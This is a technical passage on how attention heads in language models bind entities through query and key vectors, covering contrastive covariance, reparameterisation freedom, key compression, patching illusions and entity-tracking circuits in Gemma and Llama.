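$$\Delta C_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{g=1}^{n} (o_g - \bar{o})(p_g - \bar{p})^\top$$

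where $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages over all places. This removes the overall means, as Lieberum and colleagues did by hand for Chinchilla's answer letters. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so nine places can give a rank of at most eight, and nine unrelated labels would normally reach it. A rank of 2 or 3 means that the heads use a code in which the places lie along a curve or in some other compact arrangement. Neighbouring places may then be hard to tell apart, which would fit the earlier finding that positional retrieval in long lists often lands on a nearby item.

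The ordering contrast could also pick up letter information. If the query already contained a pointer to the letter Z, as in the reflexive mechanism, the correct box would match on its letter too. But a code for many letters would probably need more than three dimensions, which makes this leak less likely. The lexical contrast doesn't have this problem because the letter is the same on both sides.

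The lexical rank is harder to interpret. It doesn't keep rising as the prompts use more words, so the words must share dimensions instead of each having its own direction, and two similar items may have nearly the same lexical key. The 99% rule can also leave out several weak directions that distinguish particular words, because a direction with a tenth of the strength of the strongest one accounts for only about 1% of the squared norm.

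Rotary position embeddings add some uncertainty to both numbers. Lee and colleagues' equations leave out the rotation. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) found that rotating the keys spreads their variance over more directions. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, with equal storage, compressing keys after the rotation gave errors 41 to 64% larger than compressing them before it. The same property could therefore have a higher rank after the rotation. The rotation also encodes a token's position in its key. When every pair in a prompt is about the same length, the second box always falls at about the same position, so the ordering contrast alone can't show whether the keys carry "second" or a rough location in the text. The query is different because it always comes from the last token, which must have received information about the jam's place through the residual stream.

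### What the plots show

When Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the ordering subspace and ran PCA, the first component separated queries from keys. The next two showed a cluster for each place in the list, with queries and keys for the same place aligned. The lexical subspace gave similar clusters for items, which were easier to see with UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions by keeping neighbours together. UMAP doesn't preserve distances, so the alignment between queries and keys was visible only with PCA.

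PCA on the full queries and keys, without any contrast, also found the ordering code in the first few components. Order seems to be one of the largest sources of variation in these prompts, which explains why PCA worked so well for Dai and colleagues in the residual stream. The lexical code was not in those first components, and finding it would have required trying combinations of the others. PCA also does not estimate how many dimensions a property has.

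Lee and colleagues ran the same analysis on filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that fit a criterion. They used 2,000 prompts and the three heads that most strongly preferred the queried category. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) gave a contrast of rank one. This is weak evidence about the keys if every prompt in a contrast asks for the same category, because the query then hardly changes, and the average outer product of a constant query with any keys has rank one. The five directions together formed a subspace in which queries and keys for the same category aligned. Swapping this subspace between two keys moved attention from, for instance, fruits to animals much more than swapping five random dimensions did, but some attention stayed on the original items. They take this as a sign that the heads also use other features.

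### Swapping keys in one subspace or both

To test the binding subspaces causally, the team used 1,000 new prompts. In each, they picked a wrong box at random and swapped the ordering component, the lexical component, or both between its key and the correct box's key. They left the query unchanged and measured where the head attended.

Swapping either component moved some of the attention from the correct box to the chosen wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect.

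Suppose a head adds the two signals. The ordering match and the lexical match each contribute 2 to the correct box's score, after scaling, and nothing to the scores of the other eight boxes.

| Components swapped | Weight on the correct box | Weight on the chosen wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Ordering only | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Lexical only | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.87 |

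After one swap, each of the two boxes has one kind of match, so they tie. After both swaps, they have traded places. In a head that used only order, the ordering swap alone would make the boxes trade places, and the lexical swap would have no effect.

The same pattern could arise if the two subspaces overlapped and each contained part of a single signal. This is unlikely for the lexical subspace, because the two prompts in the lexical contrast use the same place in the list, so the difference between them can't reflect place. It would still help to know the angles between the two subspaces, or what happens when their shared part is removed before a swap.

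The random control is fairly lenient. A random subspace with 13 of 128 dimensions contains on average about a tenth of the squared difference between two keys, while a subspace built from differences between keys normally contains much more. Swapping the recovered subspace therefore normally changes the keys more, which could explain some of the difference in effect. A stricter control would use 13 directions with as much variance as the recovered ones but unrelated to the pairs. The swap is milder than many interventions because each component a key receives already occurs in another key in the same prompt.

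All these results are about where a single head attends, not about the model's answer.

### Dividing the score among the subspaces

Swaps show that a subspace matters, but not how much of the score on a given prompt comes from it. Attention scores are linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues split the query into an ordering part, a lexical part and a remainder:

$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\, q, \qquad q_{\text{lex}} = P_{\text{lex}}\,(q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_{\text{rest}} = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{lex}}$$

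Here $P_{\text{order}}$ and $P_{\text{lex}}$ are the projectors onto the query-side directions of the two contrasts. Each part of the query contributes its dot product with the key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and the three contributions add up exactly to the score.

The answer depends on which projection comes first, unless the two subspaces are perpendicular. For example, if the ordering direction is $(1, 0)$ and the lexical direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, a query $(2, 1)$ and a key $(1, 1)$ have an unscaled dot product of 3.

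| Projected first | Ordering part | Lexical part | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 2.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Lexical | 0.80 | 2.80 | −0.60 |

The first row suggests a head that relies mainly on order, and the second a head that relies mainly on the word. Anything the two subspaces share counts towards whichever one is projected onto first. Lee and colleagues start with the ordering subspace because it has fewer dimensions. When the subspaces overlap, it would be more honest to report the results from both projection orders as a range.

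In their example, the head appears to rely more on the lexical part than on the ordering part. They caution that this may only reflect the lexical part's higher rank, since a larger subspace captures more of any vector. The breakdown also reveals small errors. The ordering part gave some score to Box B and the lexical part gave some to Box A, both of which were wrong. These errors would barely show in the attention pattern after the softmax, because the correct box's score is far enough above the others.

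Much of the score remains unexplained, and how much this matters depends on how the unexplained part varies between boxes. If it is the same for all nine, it doesn't affect which box the head attends to most, and might only reflect a general tendency to attend to box letters. If it is higher for the correct box, the head must be using something that neither contrast captures, such as the reflexive mechanism, which Lee and colleagues describe but don't build a contrast for. Totals for single tokens can't distinguish these cases, so it would be better to report how much each part contributes to the gap between the correct box's score and the average of the others.

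The formula also uses only the query-side basis. A key can have a component along one of the query's ordering directions for reasons unrelated to the key's place in the list, and the split would still count that component as ordering.

### Choosing the property in advance

The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method finds only properties someone has thought to look for. The positive and negative pairs define the property, and the SVD will return a subspace for nearly any definition under which the two groups differ. In the box prompts, a single definition can also cover two properties, because place in the list and membership of a pair always agree. The ordering contrast therefore can't show which of them the key encodes. Separating them would require prompts with crossed pairs, such as those in which the second person mentioned lives in the first country mentioned.

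Some methods don't need such labels. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each activation of an image model into an overall average, a part that depends on position and a remainder that represents content. It then applies SVD to the query-key interactions to find paired query and key directions and determine whether position, content or both drive each pair. On the box prompt, this kind of split would separate the effect of position from everything else, but the "jam" and "second" signals in the residual stream would probably both end up in the remainder.

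*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divides the weights of a small model into subcomponents and examines which pairs of them produce a head's scores. One pair joins a query subcomponent that is always active with a key subcomponent that responds to brackets, punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the". These two interact to some degree in almost every head, and the strength of the interaction depends on the distance between the tokens. The authors had to name the pair "previous syntax boundary" themselves after finding it. To explain why the model carries this information forward, they would have to trace how later components use the values.

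Interpretation therefore comes last instead of first, and it may be no easier. Lee and colleagues expect two difficulties with a label-free version of their method. The features would have different numbers of dimensions, so the method would have to determine which directions belong together. Several components might also have the same visible effect. In the box prompt, an ordering component and a lexical component both direct the head to Z, so someone who found them without labels would still need prompts in which they lead to different boxes to tell them apart.

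Contrasts between queries and keys also leave out the values. The same subtraction works on values, as Ge and colleagues found when they compared them under relevant and irrelevant questions. In Qwen3-4B, the heads whose keys changed most were often not those whose values changed most (the correlation was 0.34), and the key signal peaked in the middle layers while the value signal peaked in late ones. Because their contrast is about relevance rather than binding, it doesn't show whether the value at Z in the box prompt carries only the letter or also some of the information about "jam" and "second" in the key that draws attention to Z.

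## What a query or key vector cannot show by itself

A key has an effect only through its dot products with queries, so the key alone can't show what it contributes. This is true even in the binding experiments, where keys often carry an ordering ID and values often carry the answer, which seems to support the common explanation of a key as a label and a value as the content stored under it.

### Keys as roles, values as fillers

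*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) develops the label-and-content reading most fully. It draws on vector symbolic architectures, a family of schemes for storing structured information in vectors. These schemes bind a *role*, such as "subject of the sentence", to a *filler*, the word that occupies it. They add the bound pairs together and later use a role to retrieve its filler. In Dhayalkar's account, queries and keys supply the roles, values supply the fillers, and the attention weights retrieve the fillers.

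The mathematics supports the analogy. A closely related scheme binds with outer products, so the stored pairs form one matrix, and multiplying it by a query gives

$$M = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad Mq = \sum_j (k_j^\top q)\, v_j$$

This is attention without the softmax. If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors and the query equals the key at Z, the result is exactly the value at Z. Dhayalkar expects attention to come closest to this ideal when keys are nearly perpendicular and each query attends to few tokens. Dhayalkar acknowledges that real models meet these conditions only partly, because heads often have several functions and earlier layers mix roles with fillers.

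The architecture makes an attention head use keys for matching and move values, whatever they contain. The claim that keys contain roles and values contain fillers is stronger, and several of the earlier experiments contradict it.

Suppose a prompt says that the coffee is in Box Z and asks what Box Z contains. A head that retrieves by order needs the key at "coffee" to contain only the pair's position in the order, and that key may contain little about coffee. This fits the role-filler account. A head that follows a reflexive pointer needs the key to contain the identity of coffee, which is the filler. In the stories about beliefs, the ordering ID "first drink" at the "beer" token is the payload of one lookback and the address of the next, so the same information belongs to the value in one head and to the key in another.

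The account also covers little of how a pair forms, because another component forms the pair before the head computes its keys and values.

### One head, many sets of coordinates

Even a correct statement about what a key contains may depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Take any invertible $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $A$, and change every query and key of a head as follows:

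$$q' = Aq, \qquad k' = A^{-\top}k$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The scores stay the same, because

$$q'^\top k' = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k = q^\top k$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top}W_K$ makes this change in the weights without altering any of the model's outputs. The freedom to choose $A$ is the head's *reparameterisation freedom*. The first numerical example, which doubles one coordinate of the queries and halves it in the keys, is a special case.

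The freedom affects the contrastive-covariance method directly. In the two-dimensional example of that method, $\Delta C$ had a single nonzero entry of 4, and one of the matched pairs was $q = (1,1)$ and $k = (2,1)$. Now let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
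| Query | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Key | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Dot product | 3 | 3 |
| Rows of $\Delta C$ | (4, 0), (0, 0) | (4, −4), (0, 0) |
| Rank and trace of $\Delta C$ | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Singular value | 4 | 5.66 |
| Query direction of the feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Key direction of the feature | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Part of the dot product credited to the feature | 2 | 4 |
| Remainder | 1 | −1 |

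We find the credited part as Lee and colleagues do, by projecting the query onto the feature's query direction and taking the dot product with the key. The feature accounts for 2 in one set of coordinates and 4 in the other, out of a total of 3 in both, though the head computes the same function. The results differ because an orthogonal projection splits the query into perpendicular parts, and $A$ doesn't keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular.

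The rule for the contrastive covariance shows what survives. Since $qk^\top$ becomes $Aqk^\top A^{-1}$,

$$\Delta C' = A\,\Delta C\,A^{-1}$$

Two matrices related in this way have the same exact rank, trace and eigenvalues. The trace cannot change because it is the average difference in dot product between matched and mismatched pairs. The singular values can change, and so can the number of them needed to reach 99% of the squared norm. If $\Delta C$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, its first singular value accounts for 80% of the squared norm, so two dimensions are needed. If the top right entry of $A$ is 10 instead of 1, the first singular value of the transformed matrix accounts for more than 99.9%, so one dimension is enough. The ranks that Lee and colleagues report for order and for words could in principle change in the same way.

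Swapping part of a key has the same problem. Suppose we replace the component of the key $(2,1)$ along the feature's key direction with the corresponding component of another token's key, $(0,3)$. The dot product with the query falls from 3 to 1 in the original coordinates, but to 0 in the new ones.

An attribution that uses the query and key directions together avoids the discrepancy. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ span the two subspaces, define

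$$\Pi = U\,(V^\top U)^{-1}\,V^\top$$

and credit the feature with $(\Pi q)^\top k$. This gives 2 in both sets of coordinates above. If $V^\top U$ has no inverse, some query direction for the property has a zero dot product with every key direction for it, so the head doesn't compare the property along that direction. The formula works only with the complete subspaces, since a 99% cut-off can select different ones in different coordinates. Researchers can also translate the query directions into the residual stream. The span of $W_K^\top U$ shows which features at the earlier token those queries respond to, and $A$ cancels out of it.

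Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for some quantity, that quantity is not a property of the function. The norms, cosines and principal components of queries and keys all fail this test. One example in the paper is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

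The clusters in the plots by Lee and colleagues are more reliable evidence than the alignment between queries and keys. An invertible change of coordinates keeps separate clusters separate, at least in the full subspace. But it moves queries and keys differently, so a query cluster that lies beside its key cluster in one set of coordinates may lie apart from it in another.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that how an attention head divides its scale between queries and keys can have practical consequences. Engineers often choose which heads to remove by the size of their gradients, which depends on this division. Two versions of one text classifier made identical predictions, but ranking their heads by gradient size selected different heads for four of the 22 removals. After the removals, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%.

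Yao, Li and Liu accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. They argue that anyone who wants to generalise from the geometry must therefore show that it recurs across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

### What narrows the freedom in real models

Current models don't allow every choice of $A$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies the weight changes that leave the function computed by multi-head attention the same. Without rotary position embedding, and outside exceptional cases, the only such changes are reordering the heads, applying any invertible matrix to a head's query-key side, and applying another to its value-output side. These redundancies make up a small share of the weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*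 (Morrow, 2026) estimates the share at about $1/(2H)$ for a layer with $H$ heads, or 1.6% with 32 heads.

With rotary embedding, the change of basis $A$ has to preserve the scores at every distance between tokens, so it can only rotate each pair of coordinates and scale it uniformly. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384, an angle and a scale for each of the 64 pairs. The value-output side keeps its full freedom, so angles and singular values in value space still depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

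Rotary embedding therefore rules out the example above if the two coordinates form one pair, but the scale can still differ from pair to pair. For example, we can take one coordinate from each of two pairs, with $(1,1)$ as the feature's query direction, $(2,0)$ as the rotated query and $(1,0)$ as the rotated key. Orthogonal projection then attributes 1 of the dot product of 2 to the feature. If we triple the first pair in every query and divide it by three in every key, the dot product is still 2, but the amount attributed to the feature rises to 1.8.

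Sharing keys between query heads leaves fewer independent choices of key coordinates. In Mistral-7B, each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so one change of key coordinates has to work for four query heads at once. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) gives this result for scaling, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives it for rotations. Each group still has as much freedom as a single head. But its four query heads share one key space, so we can meaningfully ask whether two of them read the same key subspace.

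Training also makes some coordinates more likely than others. The loss depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, which ties their gradients $G_Q$ and $G_K$ together. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) derives an identity of this kind for heads without positional encoding. In the notation used here, it is

$$W_Q G_Q^\top = G_K W_K^\top$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ stays constant. Adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes this difference fade to zero. The head is then *balanced*, and only rotations and reflections keep it balanced. These don't affect singular values or the credit from an orthogonal projection.

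Real optimisers don't follow this idealised path exactly, but trained models seem to end up fairly close to balance in overall scale. In eight public models, Kim found that balancing the paired matrices required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. This result doesn't show that each rotary pair is balanced separately.

Before measuring anything, researchers could use one scale per rotary pair to make the query and key weights in that pair equally large. Equivalent versions of a head would then differ only by rotations, so two teams that started from different versions would get the same singular values. Those values would still depend on the choice to balance the weights this way.

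### Parts of a key that make no difference

Some of the variation in keys has no effect on attention in any coordinates. If we add the same vector $c$ to every key, each dot product becomes

$$q^\top(k_j + c) = q^\top k_j + q^\top c$$

The extra term is the same for every token the query can attend to, so the softmax weights don't change. In the first numerical example, the keys at O, Z and H were $(0,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the query was $(2,1)$. Adding $(10,-7)$ to each key raises all three dot products by 13 and leaves the weight on Z at 0.87. But the cosine similarity between the keys at O and Z rises from 0 to 0.9999, so someone who looked only at the keys might conclude that the head barely distinguishes these boxes.

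This explains why, as Morrow proves, some bias terms in attention have no effect. In a head without rotary embedding, the key bias adds the same vector to every key, so training could make it very large without changing the model's behaviour. With rotary embedding, the model rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, so the bias can make the head favour some distances over others.

Adding a constant vector $c$ to every query can change the attention weights, unlike adding one to every key, because it adds $c^\top k_j$ to each dot product, and this term varies between tokens. A constant part of the query can therefore make a head consistently favor certain keys, like those for correct answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Contrastive covariance removes a vector common to all keys if the matched and mismatched pairs use the same queries.

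Measures that don't depend on the choice of coordinates can still include parts of the QK matrix that have no effect on attention. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares the size of the change that rotary embedding makes to a head's QK matrix with the size of the unrotated matrix. In four models, heads that behave more like induction heads had lower values, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Reparameterisation doesn't affect this measure, but any components of the matrix that only raise or lower all of a query's scores together do. Bento expects weight decay to keep these components small.

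### Decodable is not the same as used

If a linear probe can identify the jam from one head's key at Z, the information is *decodable* from that key. The head can *use* it only if some query has a component along the key directions that encode it, and the resulting difference in scores is large enough, given the competing tokens' scores, to meaningfully change the attention weights.

Decoding a feature from a key is weak evidence that the head uses it, because keys pick up many features incidentally. A feature in the residual stream disappears from a key only if $W_K$ maps its direction exactly to zero. Most features therefore leave at least a faint trace, which a probe can amplify with large weights. Four query heads also share each key, and a feature in it may serve only one of them.

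For example, suppose the first coordinate of a key encodes a box's place in the list and the second encodes its contents. Two boxes have the keys $(1,5)$ and $(2,-5)$, and every query is $(1,0)$. The contents would be easier to decode with a probe than the place, but they don't affect the head's attention scores because the second coordinate of every query is zero.

Yao, Li and Liu give a measure that takes the queries into account. For the $n$ queries that actually occur, it averages the squared change in dot product when a key $\tilde{k}$ replaces a key $k$:

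$$D(k, \tilde{k}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( q_i^\top k - q_i^\top \tilde{k} \big)^2$$

The result is the same in all coordinates, because reparameterisation leaves every query-key dot product unchanged. For the two keys above, it is 1, whereas their ordinary squared distance is 101. When both keys come from the same prompt, adding the same vector to all keys doesn't change the result either.

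One could check whether a head uses the jam's identity by comparing the keys at Z from two prompts that differ only in the item, as in the lexical contrast. The result would depend on the choice of queries, since averaging over all of them could hide a feature that matters only when the question is about jam. Even if no query in the sample reads a feature, a query from another kind of question might.

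Rosario Freytes (2026) proves in *Architecture Before the Formula* that two encodings can both preserve every distinction between inputs and still differ in what a limited receiver can extract. This is an abstract version of the difference between decodable and used information. A head is a very limited receiver because each query extracts only one number from each key.

### Why keys compress better than queries

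A result in *Thin Keys, Full Values* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that keys contain less than queries. The researchers used SVD to replace GPT-2's key matrices, query matrices or both with lower-rank approximations, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With the full matrices, which have rank 768, perplexity was 24.91.

| Rank kept in each layer | Increase, keys compressed | Increase, queries compressed |
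|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 384 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 256 | 10% | 62% |
| 192 | 26% | 181% |

This is useful because stored keys take up memory, while a model can discard each query after use. In Mistral-7B, cutting the stored keys to a quarter of their size and briefly retraining the query and key matrices gave a perplexity only 2.0% higher than that of an uncompressed model with the same retraining.

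The table doesn't show how many dimensions one head's keys need, because the researchers decomposed the key matrix of a whole layer, which combines 12 heads. The approximation limits the number of residual-stream directions from which all the heads together form their keys. A rank of 192 averages 16 per head, but any single head could still use all 64 of its dimensions.

The table also doesn't show that queries carry more information than keys. A head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, but the SVD of either matrix alone depends on the choice of coordinates. If we multiplied one head's keys by 100 and divided its queries by 100, the original model would behave exactly as before, but the approximation would preserve that head's keys at the expense of other heads' keys.

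For a single head without rotary embedding or biases, we can remove the asymmetry by taking the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ and splitting each singular value equally between the query and key matrices. Truncating either matrix to rank $r$ then gives the same QK matrix. The compression method relies on the same kind of freedom when it moves the factor discarded from the key matrix into the query matrix, so that queries and keys have the same dimension.

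Keys and queries may still differ across a layer in more than scale. For instance, the heads might form their keys from much the same residual-stream directions and their queries from more varied ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish this possibility from differences in scale.

Perplexity on ordinary text is also a poor guide to binding, which may matter for only a few tokens. With keys a quarter of their original size, Mistral-7B scored 80.7% on a test of everyday sentence completion, against 81.3% for the uncompressed model with the same retraining. On school mathematics problems, it scored 25.8% against 29.9%, and retraining on similar problems closed most of that gap. The experiments didn't include a binding task, so the directions that compression removes could still matter for binding.

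### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Interventions show what happens when a direction changes, so they are better evidence than probes that the model uses that direction. But patching a subspace can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how.

Suppose the keys at O and Z are $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the query is $(0,1)$. Only the first coordinate of the keys distinguishes the boxes, but the query is zero in that coordinate. Both dot products are therefore zero, and exchanging the whole keys changes neither.

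Now we exchange only the components along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The keys differ by $(4,0)$, which has a component of $(2,2)$ along the diagonal. The key at O becomes $(0,2)$ and the key at Z becomes $(0,-2)$, so the dot products are now 2 and −2 and the head prefers O. The diagonal combines a difference that the head ignores with a coordinate in which the boxes don't differ. It can still seem to encode which box to attend to, because it separates the two boxes and exchanging it redirects attention.

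Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. In general, the misleading direction is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

They found such a direction inside an MLP of GPT-2 small by applying DAS, a method that trains a subspace to make interventions succeed, to the sentences about Mary and John. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that patching that one direction had an effect of 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole activation had an effect of −8%, slightly the wrong way. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output.

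Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall, which may explain why others could edit a fact in a layer that didn't seem to store it. They don't reject subspace patching in general, and they consider it less prone to the illusion in the residual stream. They also used DAS to find a one-dimensional subspace for the position of the names, then confirmed its role with experiments on how the model uses it.

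Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the subspaces.

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same facts. In the example, exchanging the component along $(1,-1)$ has exactly the opposite effect of exchanging the one along $(1,1)$. One could therefore say that the keys carry the information twice and that the two copies cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it implausible, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a cancelling pair. The exchange gives the same result under either description, so it can't be used to choose between them.

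Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this kind of cancellation is common. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have the opposite effect. For a single attention score, the sum is exact because the score is linear in the key.

They also found that DAS tends to select such parts, because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the whole-activation effect, it came close to that effect just before the output across fourteen models. At some places inside the network, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant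 effect. Most of the excess inside the network came from changes in attention, so a patch can make heads attend to a token differently than they would in either original run.

The whole-vector control for keys is to swap the complete keys of two boxes, which swaps their attention weights exactly if the keys already include the rotation. When Lee and colleagues swapped the ordering and lexical parts together, most of the attention moved, which is consistent with this limit. They chose their subspaces without rewarding a large effect, so their method has no built-in tendency to find misleading directions of this kind, though DAS on the same keys could find them.

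Exchanging part of a key can have a larger effect than exchanging the whole key, and this doesn't prove that the effect is an illusion. Suppose a head reads two features, one from each coordinate of the key, and the query is $(1,1)$. The keys $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$ both have a dot product of 3 with the query, because one matches better on the first feature and the other on the second. Exchanging the whole keys leaves both dot products at 3, while exchanging only the first coordinate changes them to 1 and 5.

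Makelov and colleagues suggest distinguishing this case from the illusion by patching along only the part of the direction that later computation reads. In the diagonal example, that part is the second coordinate, which is the same in both keys, so the effect disappears. In the two-feature example, the query reads the first coordinate and the keys differ in it, so the effect remains.

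## Changing queries and keys separately: the 2026 tests in Gemma and Llama

If a head compares an ID in its query with an ID in its keys, changing either ID should redirect its attention, and changing both together should not. Oh and Demberg tested this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026). One Gemma model behaved as predicted. In two Llama models, changing the keys had the predicted effect but changing the queries did not, and the researchers concluded that Llama relies more on its keys for binding.

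### Swapping the contents of boxes

The test prompts list the object in each of three boxes, then describe a swap between two of them. Suppose Box R holds a hat, Box S jam and Box T a map, and R and S swap contents. When asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "jam". It could do a *full update*, storing the new contents of every box as it reads the swap. Or it could do a *redirected lookup*, leaving the original pairs unchanged and looking up Box S's pair instead of Box R's when asked about Box R.

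To find out which, Oh and Demberg copied activations from a counterfactual prompt, either at the period after the swap or at the colon where the answer begins. If the model had made a full update by the period, the patch there should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only the box that the swap referred to. The patch at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for every box, although a patch that late could carry a finished answer. The failure at the period is more informative, but it doesn't rule out an update spread over several tokens.

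*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* runs a broader test, with prompts that put objects into seven boxes, remove them and move them between boxes. The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% accuracy (chance is 50%), while probes for which box held each mentioned object stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). If the model applied the operations one after another, the box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't. The model seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the prompt specifies the box.

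The model handles an added object much as it handles the objects in the original description. The heads that bind the new object to its box are mostly different, but the ones that pass its place to the final token use the same subspaces. The model handles removal differently, by marking the object's token in the removal sentence, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. Erasing this mark made the model name the object again. Probes could read the removal more accurately from the box number in the same sentence, but erasing it there had no effect.

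Such a mark is enough when each object appears only once. The researchers predicted three situations where it would fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

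Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 59 to 74% of the errors in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third (24% and 50%), where the model also has to keep the operations in order.

Neither kind of prompt produced evidence of a full update, but the models do process part of the change before the question. They mark a removal as they process it, and the period after a swap already carries some information about the swap.

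### The heads that redirect the lookup

Using path patching, Oh and Demberg found a small circuit for the swap task in each of four models.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
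| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The circuits are less complete than their accuracy suggests. In Gemma-9B, the average logit margin for the correct object was 8.87 in the full model but only 2.76 in the circuit.

In most of the circuits, the largest group of heads is the *dereferencers*, which seem to choose which pair to look up. Another group, the *answer retrievers*, should then fetch the object. To test these roles, the researchers copied attention patterns from a counterfactual prompt that looks up a different pair. In their example, the counterfactual answer is "egg", but the pair in the same place in the original prompt contains "rabbit". Heads that choose a place should therefore make "rabbit" more likely, and heads that carry an object, "egg".

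The dereferencers raised the logit of "rabbit" and left that of "egg" comparatively unchanged in every model except Llama-3B. The answer retrievers also favoured "rabbit" in Gemma-9B (by 2.17 logits, against −0.29 for "egg"), but favoured "egg" in the other models. The test shows what the dereferencers do in three models, but not why they attend where they do. Llama-3B is a poor model for studying how these heads choose a pair, since its supposed dereferencers failed the test.

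### Shifting the ID on one side or both

For each dereferencer, Oh and Demberg averaged the queries at the colon over prompts that require the same pair, and averaged the keys at the boxes and objects of each pair. Subtracting one pair's average query (or key) from another's gives a shift from the first pair's binding ID to the second's, as in the earlier mean-difference experiments on the residual stream.

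Let $i$ be the ID of the pair that the model should look up and $j$ the ID of another pair. The query shift changes $i$ to $j$ at the colon. The key shift swaps the IDs of the two pairs' tokens. The researchers applied each shift alone and then both together, in 300 test prompts.

They measured the effect on attention with

$$\Delta R = \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{edited}} - \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{original}}$$

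where $M_i$ and $M_j$ are the total attention weights on the two pairs. The logit shift is the corresponding change in the model's preference for the object in pair $j$ over the one in pair $i$. The switch rate is the share of prompts in which the pair with the most attention changes from $i$ to $j$. These are the results for Gemma-9B:

| What changes | Attention shift $\Delta R$ | Logit shift | Switch rate |
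|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 0.31 |
| Keys at boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Keys at objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Queries and keys at boxes and objects | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.12 |

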